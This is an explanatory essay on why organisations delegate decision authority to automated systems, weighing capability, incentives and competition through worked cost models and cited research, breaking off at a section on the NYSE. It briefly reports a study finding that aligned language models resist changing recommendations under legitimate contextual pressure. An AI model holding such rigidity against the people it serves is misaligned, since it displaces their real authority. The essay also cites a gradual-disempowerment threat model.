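# What determines how much authority organisations delegate to automated systems: incentives or technology

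## Decision authority and the rival explanations

Many kinds of organisations use software to make decisions or to help people make them. Banks use it to score loan applications, hospitals to flag suspicious scans, and trading firms to buy and sell shares. These systems differ in accuracy and in how much their owners let them decide without a person, and the two do not always vary together. One bank may use a scoring system only to advise its loan officers, while another lets a similarly accurate system grant and refuse loans by itself.

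Scholars disagree about what explains such differences. Some hold that machines receive authority once they decide well enough. Others emphasise incentives, meaning what the organisation itself gains or loses commercially, legally or politically by letting the machine decide. Others point to competitive pressure between organisations. The dispute long predates the computer. Smith (1994), in the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. The dispute has returned with "agentic" AI, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, describe how people are progressively transferring decision authority to such systems in supply chain management.

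### One refund at four levels

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a £40 kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The shop has software that reads the message, looks up the customer's past orders and works out whether a refund is due. The shop can use this software in at least four ways.

| Level | What the software does | What the clerk does | If the clerk does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
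| Recommends | Proposes a refund | Decides, and makes the payment | No refund |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the payment | Approves or rejects it | No refund |
| Acts unless vetoed | Schedules the payment for the evening | May stop it before then | The refund goes out |
| Acts alone | Pays at once | Has no part in the single case | The refund goes out |

The software may be equally accurate in all four rows, but its decision authority differs. Decision authority is the power to make a choice take effect, not just advise on it. Delegation means giving that power to another party, here an automated system, while keeping the power to withdraw it. Even a shop whose software acts alone has delegated, as long as the shop can switch the software off.

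The final column of the table shows that the largest step is from software that needs approval to software that acts unless vetoed. A busy or absent clerk blocks the refund in the first case but lets it through in the second. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyses an arrangement of this kind, called "contingent delegation", in which a subordinate starts work without prior approval and the superior can stop it afterwards, but only at a cost. The superior therefore reverses only large mistakes. The shop's rules may let it veto any refund, but if recovering one takes £15 of staff time, it will leave a mistaken £10 payment alone and pursue a mistaken £200 one.

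Real systems do not fit neatly into four categories. Trumpler and colleagues treat authority as a continuum, with the level chosen by whoever designs the process. They distinguish authority, which is the range of decisions a system may make, from autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. A system can also exercise authority early in the process. If software only sorts refund requests into "ordinary" and "suspicious", and clerks look closely only at the suspicious ones, the sorting has settled most cases before any clerk opens one.

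Some features of the task also matter, however good the machine is. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation should depend partly on reversibility (whether the result can be undone) and verifiability (how hard it is to check). Drafting an email is reversible and sending it is not, so they would put stricter limits on sending. They add that for high-consequence work, rigorous monitoring may cost so much that using a human is cheaper. These are recommendations, and organisations may well delegate differently in practice.

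### Formal and real authority

Suppose the shop's rule requires a manager to approve every refund. On an ordinary day the software sends her 400 proposals, which leaves her 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift if she does nothing else. She approves them all. Under the rule, the manager decides, but anyone who wanted to change which customers get refunds would have to change the software.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, which goes to whoever has the information. In their model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and proposes the one he prefers. His superior chooses how much effort to put into investigating them herself. If she learns enough to judge the projects, she picks her own favourite. If she does not, her best course is to approve his proposal, because choosing without information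 could leave her with a much worse project, and his favourite is on average worth something to her.

The more often a subordinate brings usable proposals, and the closer his aims are to his superior's, the less she gains by checking them. In the shop, better software will therefore reduce the manager's scrutiny by itself, and real authority will shift towards the software even though nobody has changed the rule. Aghion and Tirole also list circumstances that move real authority downwards without changing formal authority, including overload, urgency, and a superior's reputation for not interfering. The shop's own management controls several of these, including overload, since it decided that one person would handle 400 cases.

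Aghion and Tirole argue that a superior may want to give up control, and may even want to be overloaded, because a subordinate who expects her to overrule him will stop making an effort. This part of the theory does not apply to software, since a refund program works the same however often people overrule it. Organisations that delegate to software must have other reasons, such as saving wages or time.

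Organisations often delegate decisions to software they did not build. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, written at the Bank for International Settlements, describes "stacked delegation", in which a firm hands judgement to an AI model whose vendor has already limited how far its recommendations can move. The firm can rewrite its instructions to the model but cannot retrain it. Park put 20 two-way business choices to several models, first under neutral wording and then under legitimate contextual pressure. One openly available model, Meta's Llama, was tested in versions from before and after "alignment", the training that steers a model towards values its developer has chosen. The aligned version was substantially less able to change its recommendation. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so, but Park could not compare them with their own earlier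 versions, so the evidence that alignment caused their rigidity is weaker. Although the scenarios were invented, the results suggest that when a manager signs whatever the system proposes, some of the real authority may lie with the system's supplier.

A policy that requires a person to review every decision shows researchers who holds formal authority. To find out who holds real authority, they need to know how long reviewers spend on each case, what information they can see, how often they disagree with the machine's output, and what happens to them when they do.

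### Capability: authority follows competence

According to the capability explanation, organisations delegate authority to machines once the machines can decide accurately, quickly and reliably under working conditions. In its strongest form, the explanation is that delegation cannot work before that point, however enthusiastic the organisation is, and that keeping people in charge afterwards is a costly habit that will not last.

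The classic statement of the technological explanation is the economist Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that the technology of production develops in a roughly fixed order, so the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill. His evidence was that different people often make the same invention at about the same time, that technology seldom leaps ahead, and that experts can foresee its general direction. He reasoned that inventors are limited by existing knowledge and need industries able to make the parts. Watt and Boulton had great difficulty fitting a piston to a cylinder, and Babbage designed a calculating machine that the workshops of his day could not support.

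Heilbroner argued that each technology imposes a pattern of work and supervision. An eighteenth-century workshop had a master and his men, a nineteenth-century factory had managers over a mass of operatives, and a semi-automated plant needs another structure. The argument extends easily to software. A clerk cannot review each case when a system settles thousands a second, so the speed of the machine seems to determine who decides.

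Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take this argument much further in *The future of AI is already written*. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Like Heilbroner, they point to simultaneous invention. Hall in the United States and Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Bell and Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, had both developed irrigation, street grids, taxation and standing armies. They conclude that societies have little choice over which technologies they develop, and that systems that replace workers will displace tools that assist them. For example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner must still be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand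 rooms with nobody present. On this view, requiring human approval would create the same kind of bottleneck.

The same three writers, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, use capability to explain why delegation remains limited. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (May 2025), they observed that engineers kept AI coding agents on "a very short leash" even though the agents outperformed most of them on narrow tasks. They attributed this to core abilities that the agents still lacked. If this explanation is right, engineers should delegate more as agents gain those abilities.

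Simultaneous invention helps to explain why a machine appears when it does, but it does not show whether a shop will let the machine pay refunds or only recommend them. Heilbroner recognised this gap. He noted that interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England for lack of government interest or a market, but succeeded in America, where labour was expensive and government support was available. Quoting William James, he recommended a "soft determinism", and he concluded that technology was a mediating factor rather than the prime mover.

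Barnett and colleagues rely on incentives more openly than their title suggests. They say that the future follows from physical constraints and "unavoidable economic incentives", and they explain exceptions mainly by incentives. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were adequate substitutes, but could not give up nuclear weapons, which had no adequate substitute. Human cloning, they say, has not spread because its advantages would take decades to arrive. In each case the technology was feasible, and its adoption depended on how much the adopter stood to gain and how soon.

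### Incentives: owners and officials choose

According to the incentive explanation, technology usually permits several arrangements, and the people who pay for it choose the one that suits them. They do this first when they choose which machine to fund, and again when they choose which decisions it may make without a person.

The historian David Noble made the best-known case for this view in *Forces of Production* (1984), a study of automatic machine tools in the United States after the Second World War. Engineers had two ways to automate a lathe or a milling machine. In record-playback, a skilled machinist cut the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, which then guided the machine in making copies. In numerical control, programmers away from the machine converted the drawing of a part into coded instructions. Record-playback left machinists with the knowledge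 of how to cut metal and much of the control over the pace of work, both of which numerical control was expected to move to the office. Noble argued that numerical control won largely because the US Air Force paid to develop it and put it into factories, and because managers wanted control over work that machinists had long controlled.

Capability partly explains why record-playback was passed over. It could only repeat what a machinist could already do by hand, and the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complex curved surfaces that were very hard to cut that way. But later events support Noble on another point. Managers found that they still needed skilled operators to correct for worn tools, uneven castings and faulty tapes. The operators therefore kept much of the real authority over the cutting, although the office had gained formal authority.

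In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that better machines do not automatically benefit everyone, and that the direction of technology depends on who has the power to set it and what those people want. They pay particular attention to "so-so automation", which replaces workers while raising productivity very little. Self-service checkouts are a standard example, because the shop saves wages by having customers do the scanning. A refund system could gain authority in the same way. If it wrongly refused one valid claim in ten and most of those customers gave up, the shop would keep money it owed and have little reason to take the decision back from the system.

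The household refrigerator is a smaller example of the same pattern. It could have burned gas, and MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes its electric motor to the electric power industry's influence over consumers' choices decades ago. The article adds that people earn lecture fees and book contracts by predicting inevitable technologies. Mechanize has a similar stake, since its essay ends by inviting readers to apply for engineering jobs. That motive does not refute its argument. Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, answers the argument directly in a reply to the essay, where he maintains that people can speed up some technologies relative to others.

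If incentives determine delegation, organisations should give authority to poor systems where customers or the public bear the errors, and withhold it from good systems where the organisation would have to pay for them. Capability alone does not predict this pattern. Incentives are less able to explain when delegation happens. Employers have always wanted to save on wages, so that desire cannot by itself explain why they delegated authority in one decade and not in the one before.

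### Competition: selection among rivals

An organisation that dislikes delegating may do it anyway because its rivals have. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his thesis on technological determinism and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained the idea in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Historians who reject determinism often say that technology only opens a door. Dafoe agreed and added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Once one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

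On this account, the capability and incentive camps may both be describing something real, but at different scales. Dafoe recalled that an older generation of writers, including Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford, had treated technology almost as an agent with its own direction. Their critics studied archives and workshops and found people with interests and ideas, along with many abandoned designs, but no such agent. Dafoe objected that close study of individual decisions cannot explain trends that run for decades across whole societies. A researcher who sat in on one firm's meetings would see managers choosing freely, while another who compared the whole industry thirty years later might find that every surviving firm had made the same choice.

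Bertram applied similar reasoning to states and cultures in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, arguing that more advanced technology makes a society more likely to survive economic and military rivalry. Such technology therefore tends to spread, with exceptions, even if no society as a whole set out to spread it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this logic to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, consumers and citizens. If each firm and agency replaces people wherever a machine is cheaper or faster, human influence could shrink gradually without any machine seizing it.

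Competitive pressure is the loss an organisation suffers by keeping people in charge when its rivals do not. It is an incentive, but it deserves separate treatment because it limits what a single organisation can do alone. A shop with no close competitor can return decisions about refunds to its clerks whenever it likes, but a shop in a price war may be unable to unless a regulator binds all the shops at once. If this explanation is right, organisations should delegate quickly and uniformly where customers can switch easily, and much less in monopolies and public agencies. The explanation also requires that delegation bring a real advantage soon enough to matter.

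*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of a method from the building of products and from their adoption, and argues that the pace of adoption depends on how fast organisations can change. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and working practices around it. Safety requirements slow adoption further where errors are dangerous. Fast invention therefore need not mean fast adoption. Barnett and colleagues note that the computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020 and that OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. That short delay between possibility and invention is little evidence of how long an insurer would then take to let such a model decide a claim.

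### Why the question is hard, and how to examine a case

Comparing organisations with the same technology but different incentives, or the reverse, would help separate the two explanations. History rarely provides such cases because incentives and technology influence each other. Air Force funding helped to make numerical control work, and Heilbroner himself wrote that the steam-mill was as much a product of the rising inventor-manufacturer as a cause of the industrial capitalist. Technology also changes incentives, since a more accurate system reduces the expected losses from errors and, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, the benefit of checking.

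Accuracy alone also cannot settle whether a machine decides "well enough". A refund system that is wrong in 3 per cent of cases may be good enough for a shop whose customers absorb the losses, but not nearly good enough for one that must compensate them. Economists can express the threshold as a break-even error rate, below which the organisation gains by letting the machine decide. That rate depends on the organisation's share of the losses, so a capability explanation in which authority moved when the machine became good enough already includes incentives.

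Detailed cases can still separate the explanations to some extent. Four questions are useful for each.

1. **What could the system do at the time?** The relevant measure is performance under working conditions, since a laboratory score or a vendor's claim may overstate it. If a capable system had existed for years before anyone let it decide, capability was not sufficient. If an organisation gave authority to a system that performed badly, capability was not even necessary.

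2. **Who gained, and who bore the errors?** The answer should distinguish the organisation from its customers, its workers and the public. The incentive explanation gains support if authority tends to move where the savings stay inside the organisation and the mistakes fall outside it.

3. **What changed just before authority moved?** A technical advance points towards capability. A new law, a budget cut or a change in who pays for errors points towards incentives, and a rival's move points towards competition. Often several things changed together, and then the order of events matters, as does the behaviour of similar organisations that experienced only one of the changes.

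4. **Did authority move back?** Machines seldom become less capable, so a retreat usually suggests that the organisation's incentives changed, perhaps through a lawsuit or a scandal. There is an exception to watch for: an accident may reveal that the system had never been as good as its owners believed. It also matters whether real authority returned along with the formal kind, because an organisation can restore a human signature and leave the person who signs with 400 cases a day.

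## The costs and benefits an organisation weighs when it delegates

In a simple model of an organisation's costs, either a technical improvement or a change in incentives alone can change how much authority the organisation delegates.

Suppose a courier company has to decide which parcels need a refrigerated van. A clerk reads the description of each parcel and chooses. When she wrongly puts a parcel in an ordinary van, goods worth $200 spoil. The company could buy software to make the same choice. Whoever decides, the company's average cost is:

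cost per decision = operating cost + review cost + (uncaught error rate × loss per error × loss share)

The operating cost is the clerk's pay or the price of running the software. The review cost is the cost of having someone check the software's choices. The loss share is the fraction of the harm that the company bears, which here depends on its contract with customers. If the company must pay for everything that spoils, its loss share is 1. If the contract caps compensation at $50 for a $200 loss, the company's loss share is 0.25 and customers bear the other $150.

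The clerk costs $2.00 a parcel and gets 3 per cent of parcels wrong. The software costs $0.05 a parcel and gets 5 per cent wrong. Reviewing the software's work adds $0.50 a parcel. A careful reviewer catches 60 per cent of the software's errors, so 2 per cent of parcels still go wrong, while a hurried reviewer catches 15 per cent, so 4.25 per cent go wrong.

| Who decides | Cost if the company pays for all the harm | Cost if compensation is capped at $50 |
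|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $8.00 | $3.50 |
| Software alone | $10.05 | $2.55 |
| Software with careful review | $4.55 | $1.55 |
| Software with hurried review | $9.05 | $2.675 |

Careful review is the cheapest arrangement under either contract, and fewer goods spoil than when the clerk decides. If the company can get only hurried review, the contract determines who decides, even though the software is equally accurate under both. A company that pays for all the harm keeps the clerk, at $8.00. With the cap, the company lets the software act alone, at $2.55, because a hurried reviewer would cost $0.50 a parcel and save it less than $0.38 in compensation.

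The cap also hides an overall loss. Replacing the clerk with unsupervised software saves the company $0.95 a parcel but raises its customers' average losses from $4.50 to $7.50, so the company and its customers together are $2.05 a parcel worse off.

### The break-even error rate

Setting the cost of the clerk equal to the cost of the software alone gives the break-even error rate, below which the software is cheaper:

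break-even error rate = human error rate + cost saving ÷ (loss per error × loss share)

The software saves $1.95 a parcel in operating costs. If the company pays for all the harm, the software breaks even with the clerk at an error rate of 3 per cent plus 1.95 ÷ 200, or 3.975 per cent. With the cap, the break-even rate is 3 per cent plus 1.95 ÷ 50, or 6.9 per cent. The software's actual error rate is 5 per cent, so the company does better with the clerk if it pays for all the harm and with the software if the cap applies. Adding the cap would therefore shift authority to the software without any technical change. If engineers cut the error rate to 3.5 per cent, the software would beat the clerk under both contracts, and the shift in authority could fairly be attributed to technology.

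When the loss share is small enough, the software's accuracy hardly affects whether it saves the company money. At a loss share of 0.01, the break-even error rate is just over 100 per cent, so the company would save money even if the software were wrong every time. A shop that keeps the money whenever it wrongly refuses a refund has a loss share below zero.

The more an error costs, the more accurate the software must be to justify delegation. If a spoiled parcel were worth $2,000 and the company paid for all of it, the software could err on only about 3.1 per cent of parcels. At $20 a parcel, it could err on 12.75 per cent. An organisation that follows this arithmetic will delegate small decisions well before large ones, even when the same software makes both.

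Review raises the error rate an organisation can accept from software, because it catches some errors before they do harm. When the company pays for all the harm, software is a better choice than the clerk if it errs on fewer than about 9.3 per cent of parcels with a careful reviewer, or about 4.4 per cent with a hurried one. Good review therefore lets an organisation start using software that is far too inaccurate to act alone.

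### The effort of reviewers and employees

How many errors a reviewer catches depends on her own incentives. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept a machine's answer or work the case out herself, which takes time and attention. She accepts the answer whenever the expected gain from working it out is too small to justify the effort, even if she is more accurate than the machine. The problem shrinks when she has more at stake, but it disappears only if working the case out takes no effort.

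Suppose the courier's software is right 95 per cent of the time, and the reviewer would be right 97 per cent of the time if she studied each parcel. Her extra accuracy would prevent an average of $4.00 of spoilage per parcel. If she personally loses $5 for each error, perhaps through a smaller bonus, studying a parcel saves her an average of only $0.10. Unless it takes her almost no effort, she will approve what the software proposes. An organisation can therefore bear the full cost of errors and still get hurried reviews if it passes little of that cost on to the reviewer.

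*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) extends Aghion and Tirole's argument about effort to employees who make decisions alongside a machine. In the model, an employer must choose among projects whose value nobody knows at first. The employee discovers their value with probability e, and a higher e takes more effort. The AI discovers it with probability E, at no extra cost. The employer's favourite project is worth B to her, and the employee's favourite is worth αB to her, where α measures how well the employee's favourite serves her interests and is at most 1.

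If the employee has authority, he picks his favourite project when he has learned enough, and otherwise accepts the AI's proposal if there is one. The employer's expected payoff is then eαB + (1 − e)EB. If the AI has authority, its choice takes effect when it has found the best project, and the employee's choice counts only when the AI has found nothing. The employer's expected payoff is then EB + (1 − E)eαB. For any fixed level of effort, her payoff is at least as large when the AI has authority, because the AI chooses what she wants. She has a reason to leave authority with the employee only if he works harder when he has it.

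In the model, a manager works harder when he has authority than when the AI has it, because his research is wasted less often. Suppose a company is hiring. Its best candidate is worth $100,000 to it, and the hiring manager's favourite is worth $90,000. The AI finds the best candidate 40 per cent of the time, and the manager gets half as much satisfaction from that candidate as from his favourite. Under a simple version of the effort cost that Athey and colleagues use, he learns enough to choose 80 per cent of the time if he has authority and 60 per cent if the AI has it. The company expects $80,000 with the manager in charge and $72,400 with the AI in charge. If he still learned enough only 60 per cent of the time when he was in charge, the company would expect $70,000.

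The same example shows why a company might avoid buying a better AI. Without an AI, this manager would investigate so thoroughly that he always found a candidate, and the company would expect $90,000. An AI with authority improves on that only if it finds the best candidate at least about 89 per cent of the time. Below that level, the company loses more from the manager's reduced effort than it gains from the AI's help. The numbers are extreme because this version of the model assumes that an unaided manager never fails. More generally, whether a more reliable AI hurts the employer depends on how sharply the employee's effort falls as the AI improves.

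Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types by who holds authority and whether the organisation would benefit from improving the AI.

| | Organisation wants a better AI | Organisation gains from a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI has authority | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Human has authority | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

An antagonistic AI makes proposals that the employee dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid them. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives the example of a manager who prefers to hire people like himself. An AI that ranks candidates without his bias may push him to read every application, looking for arguments for his own choice. The company gets more effort from him, but his bias remains. If it lets the AI overrule him, it reduces the bias but gives him less reason to read the applications.

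Athey and colleagues do not test their model against data. It should matter most where people can discover things the machine cannot, as with an unusual job applicant or badly marked roadworks, and little for a clerk who sees the same parcel description as the software. Once E is at least as large as α, the employer does best to give the AI authority however hard the employee would work, which favours the capability explanation.

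### Prediction and judgment

The discussion so far has assumed that the courier knows what an error costs, but an organisation often has to work that out first. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) divide a decision into prediction and judgment. Prediction uses available information to estimate something unknown, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. They use "judgment" to mean working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. They argue that recent advances in AI have made prediction cheaper, but that people still have to supply the judgment.

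Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The bank would refuse a payment it knew was fraudulent. When it is unsure, it needs to weigh the harm of refusing an honest customer against the harm of paying a thief. Suppose refusing an honest payment costs the bank $15 in lost fees and goodwill, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. The bank should then refuse any payment with more than about a 4.8 per cent chance of being fraudulent. Once somebody has worked out this threshold, a programmer can write it into the software, and the bank no longer needs a person to look at each payment.

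However, that person writes down the costs to the bank, which may differ from the costs to everyone. The judgment an organisation encodes therefore depends partly on its own share of the losses. If shops had to absorb half of each fraudulent payment, the bank's loss would fall to $150 and its cut-off would rise to about 9.1 per cent, so it would approve more fraud with the same predictions.

In the formal model, a decision-maker can take a safe action with a known result or a risky one that may turn out better or worse. If she cannot tell which situations favour the risky action, she takes the safe one even when she can predict the situation perfectly. Prediction and judgment are therefore usually more valuable together than apart, although this can reverse when judgment is very easy. In radiology, for example, software may predict that a mass in the liver has a one-in-three chance of being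 malignant, but somebody still has to decide whether that chance justifies an invasive test.

Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will take over decisions in common situations and in the rarest, most confusing ones. In common situations, people have learned the best action and can program it. In the rarest, nobody can predict well enough to improve on a standard response, which a machine can also apply. People would keep the situations in between, which a machine can recognise but for which nobody has yet settled what to do. Better prediction would at first bring more situations into this middle group and create more work for human judgment, so it need not reduce human authority straight away. That work might later shrink as organisations studied those judgments and programmed them.

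### Fixed costs and scale

An organisation also pays to set up a system. It may have to collect examples, connect old databases, train staff and rewrite procedures. If these fixed costs total F and the organisation makes N decisions, they add F ÷ N to the cost of each one.

Suppose the courier pays for all spoilage and can arrange careful review, so that the software saves it $3.45 a parcel compared with the clerk. If the system costs $100,000 to set up, the company needs about 29,000 parcels to recover the money. A national courier may handle that many in a morning, but a village courier may never handle that many and will keep its clerk, even though it could buy the same software and faces the same liability.

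*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much work firms could cost-effectively automate with computer vision, software that interprets images. Fortune (2024) quoted its finding that such work accounts for only 23 per cent of the pay exposed to the technology. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* contrasts that figure with the 80 per cent of vision tasks that were technically feasible to automate, and attributes the gap to the "last mile", the expense of adapting a general system to a particular business.

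Several of the same researchers have since replaced the yes-or-no choice with a choice of degree. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a firm chooses how accurate a vision system to build and leaves the remaining work to people. Their experiments show that extra data and computing bring diminishing gains in accuracy. For a task with two possible answers, such as whether a part has a defect, a small system replaced about 80 per cent of the human work and a larger one about 91 per cent. With 500 possible answers, the small system replaced 35 per cent and the larger one 75 per cent. A firm may therefore recover the cost of a fairly good system but not of a nearly perfect one.

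Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the United States. When each firm had to develop its own system, automation was worthwhile for 10.8 per cent of the pay that vision systems could in principle replace, with 2.4 per cent in fully automated tasks and 8.4 per cent in partly automated ones. The total rose to 99.6 per cent, nearly all of it full automation, when one system could serve the whole economy. The 10.8 per cent and the earlier 23 per cent come from different methods, so the lower figure does not mean that automation became less attractive in two years.

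These results suggest that large firms will automate before small ones, and that small firms will follow when suppliers sell a shared service. They are less informative about decision authority, because partial automation in this model means that people still do some of the work, and a firm might have them do it without letting them stop the machine. Li and colleagues also based the required accuracy for each task on a survey of people who knew the work, and they leave the cost of errors to future research. The model therefore cannot show what happens when a firm decides it can tolerate lower accuracy because its customers bear the cost of the mistakes.

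### The price of a completed task

Providers of language models charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 10 to 59 per cent. Prices of individual models barely moved, and nearly all of the fall came from new models that could do more at a similar price. An organisation therefore has to keep switching models to benefit, and measure the error rate again after each switch.

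The price of a finished task matters more to an organisation than the price of a token, since a model may produce many thousands of tokens on one problem. The evidence conflicts on whether the price per task has fallen. Zhu's data do not establish that it has, but the token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026 and the data cover few of the cheapest capable models. Zhu also reports an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of the cheapest way to complete a task has fallen about thirteen-fold a year since 2023.

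Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell less sharply, to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall five- to ten-fold each year.

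Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined whether a budget limit would keep the most capable AI systems out of ordinary use. It measured how long a task systems could complete at least half the time while costing no more than a set fraction of what a person would charge. With limits from a quarter down to one thirty-second of the human cost, it found progress about as fast under a fixed limit as without one. Redwood acknowledges that this result may be biased, because models complete few of the longest tasks, and the ones they do complete may be the cheap ones.

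Cheaper computing changes some delegation decisions much more than others. The courier's software costs $0.05 a parcel, and making it free would raise the break-even error rate only from 3.975 to 4 per cent. Suppose an AI agent uses $40 of computing on a job for which an engineer charges $100. If the engineer errs 3 per cent of the time and each error costs the firm $1,000, the agent's break-even rate is 9 per cent. Cutting the agent's computing cost to $4 would raise that rate to 12.6 per cent, so the firm could accept an agent it had rejected as too unreliable.

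### Speed and rival firms

Software also decides faster than people. Suppose a parcel that the courier sorts at once can leave on the afternoon van, which is worth $3.00 to the company, but any review would make it miss the van. If the company pays for all the harm, software alone now costs it $10.05 − $3.00, or $7.05, which is less than the clerk at $8.00 or hurried review at $9.05. The company would now choose software over those two options because it is faster, although neither its accuracy nor who pays for errors has changed. Careful review would still be cheaper, at $4.55, unless the earlier van was worth more than $5.50.

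Speed is often valuable mainly because customers can go to a faster rival, as in share trading, where firms compete over fractions of a second. Imagine two couriers that share 1,000 parcels a day. Each earns $5.00 a parcel before the costs of deciding, and each contract caps compensation at $50. A courier makes $3.45 a parcel with careful review and $2.45 without it. Customers notice late deliveries but do not know which courier spoils more goods. If both couriers make the same choice, they get 500 parcels each. If only one drops review, it gets 800 because its service is faster.

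| Daily profit (first company, second company) | Second keeps review | Second drops review |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps review | $1,725, $1,725 | $690, $1,960 |
| First drops review | $1,960, $690 | $1,225, $1,225 |

Each company makes more by dropping review, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it, and each earns $500 a day less than if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company that brought its reviewers back alone would cut its profit from $1,225 to $690. A rule requiring both to review would raise both companies' profits and reduce spoilage.

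Making the couriers pay for all the harm would stop the race to drop review here, because each unreviewed parcel would cost $10.05 to decide and bring in only $5.00. But where extra customers are profitable enough, firms may drop review even though they pay for every mistake. If each parcel earned $20, a company that dropped review while its rival kept it would make $7,960 a day, compared with $7,725 if both kept it.

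### What firms report

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, covered 1,719 people at many kinds of organisation in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation had moved AI agents beyond trials in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among those at smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22 per cent. One in five respondents said operating costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI.

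Fixed costs could explain the gap between large and small organisations, although large firms also have more departments in which to try AI. The survey suggests that these costs include redesigning work, which may cost more than buying the software. Among the 92 respondents whose organisations reported the greatest financial benefit from AI, nearly three-quarters said they had fundamentally redesigned how work was done, compared with only a quarter of the others.

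Adoption has grown, but only 37 per cent of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year before. Large firms may still be paying the fixed costs, with the savings to come later. Competition may also explain the result, since two couriers that both drop review automate more and earn less. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. All its answers are self-reported, and it did not measure how much authority the agents had. A firm counts as scaling agents whether they draft contracts for lawyers to approve or act alone.

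### What the model leaves out

The model treats an organisation as a single person who wants to reduce costs. In a real company, the manager who buys the software may have other aims, such as leading a fashionable project or protecting a large team. The manager's department may also bear only some of the company's costs. If the courier's sorting department keeps the savings on wages while the legal department pays the compensation, the sorting manager's loss share is zero, even if the contract makes the company pay for every loss. The manager may then delegate even when doing so makes the company worse off.

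The model also assumes that the organisation knows the error rate, but the courier may learn about spoiled goods only from complaints. If one customer in ten complains at first, software that errs on 5 per cent of parcels will appear to err on 0.5 per cent, and the company will put its cost at $1.05 a parcel when the true figure may be $10.05. If the other customers never complain, the company in effect bears only a small share of the loss. If they discover the problem later and sue together, the company has miscalculated, and may take authority back from software that has not changed.

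An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen separately or all at once. Clerks who make separate mistakes spoil a few parcels a day, while one faulty software update can make a system misread every parcel of insulin in the country on the same morning. The average loss over a year might be equal, but the company using the software could go bankrupt before the year ends, and the harm would fall mostly on customers who need insulin.

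Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, show that it can be rational to delegate one kind of decision to a system whose aims differ from one's own, if the system is accurate enough, but that delegating every kind of decision requires almost perfect agreement. Delegation can also change the decisions themselves. They point out that a more capable system can reach situations that a person would never have faced, for better or worse. An error rate measured on cases a clerk chose may therefore be a poor guide to performance after delegation.

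Finally, taking authority back costs money. Suppose that once the courier dismisses its clerks, hiring and training new ones would add $1.00 a parcel over its planning period. If the courier pays for all the harm, it hands the decision to unsupervised software when the error rate is below 3.975 per cent, but takes it back only when the rate exceeds 4.475 per cent. Between those rates, it keeps its clerks if it still has them and otherwise keeps the unsupervised software.

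## Stock exchanges: from trading floor to automatic execution

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) fits the simple model less neatly than the courier company, whose only aim was to keep its costs down. Until 2006 the NYSE belonged to its members, many of whom earned their living on a trading floor that computers could replace. Computers were matching buyers and sellers of shares elsewhere by the 1970s, but people did most of this work at the NYSE until October 2006. Eighteen months earlier, US regulators had voted to change which of the NYSE's prices rival markets had to respect.

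### What specialists and floor brokers decided

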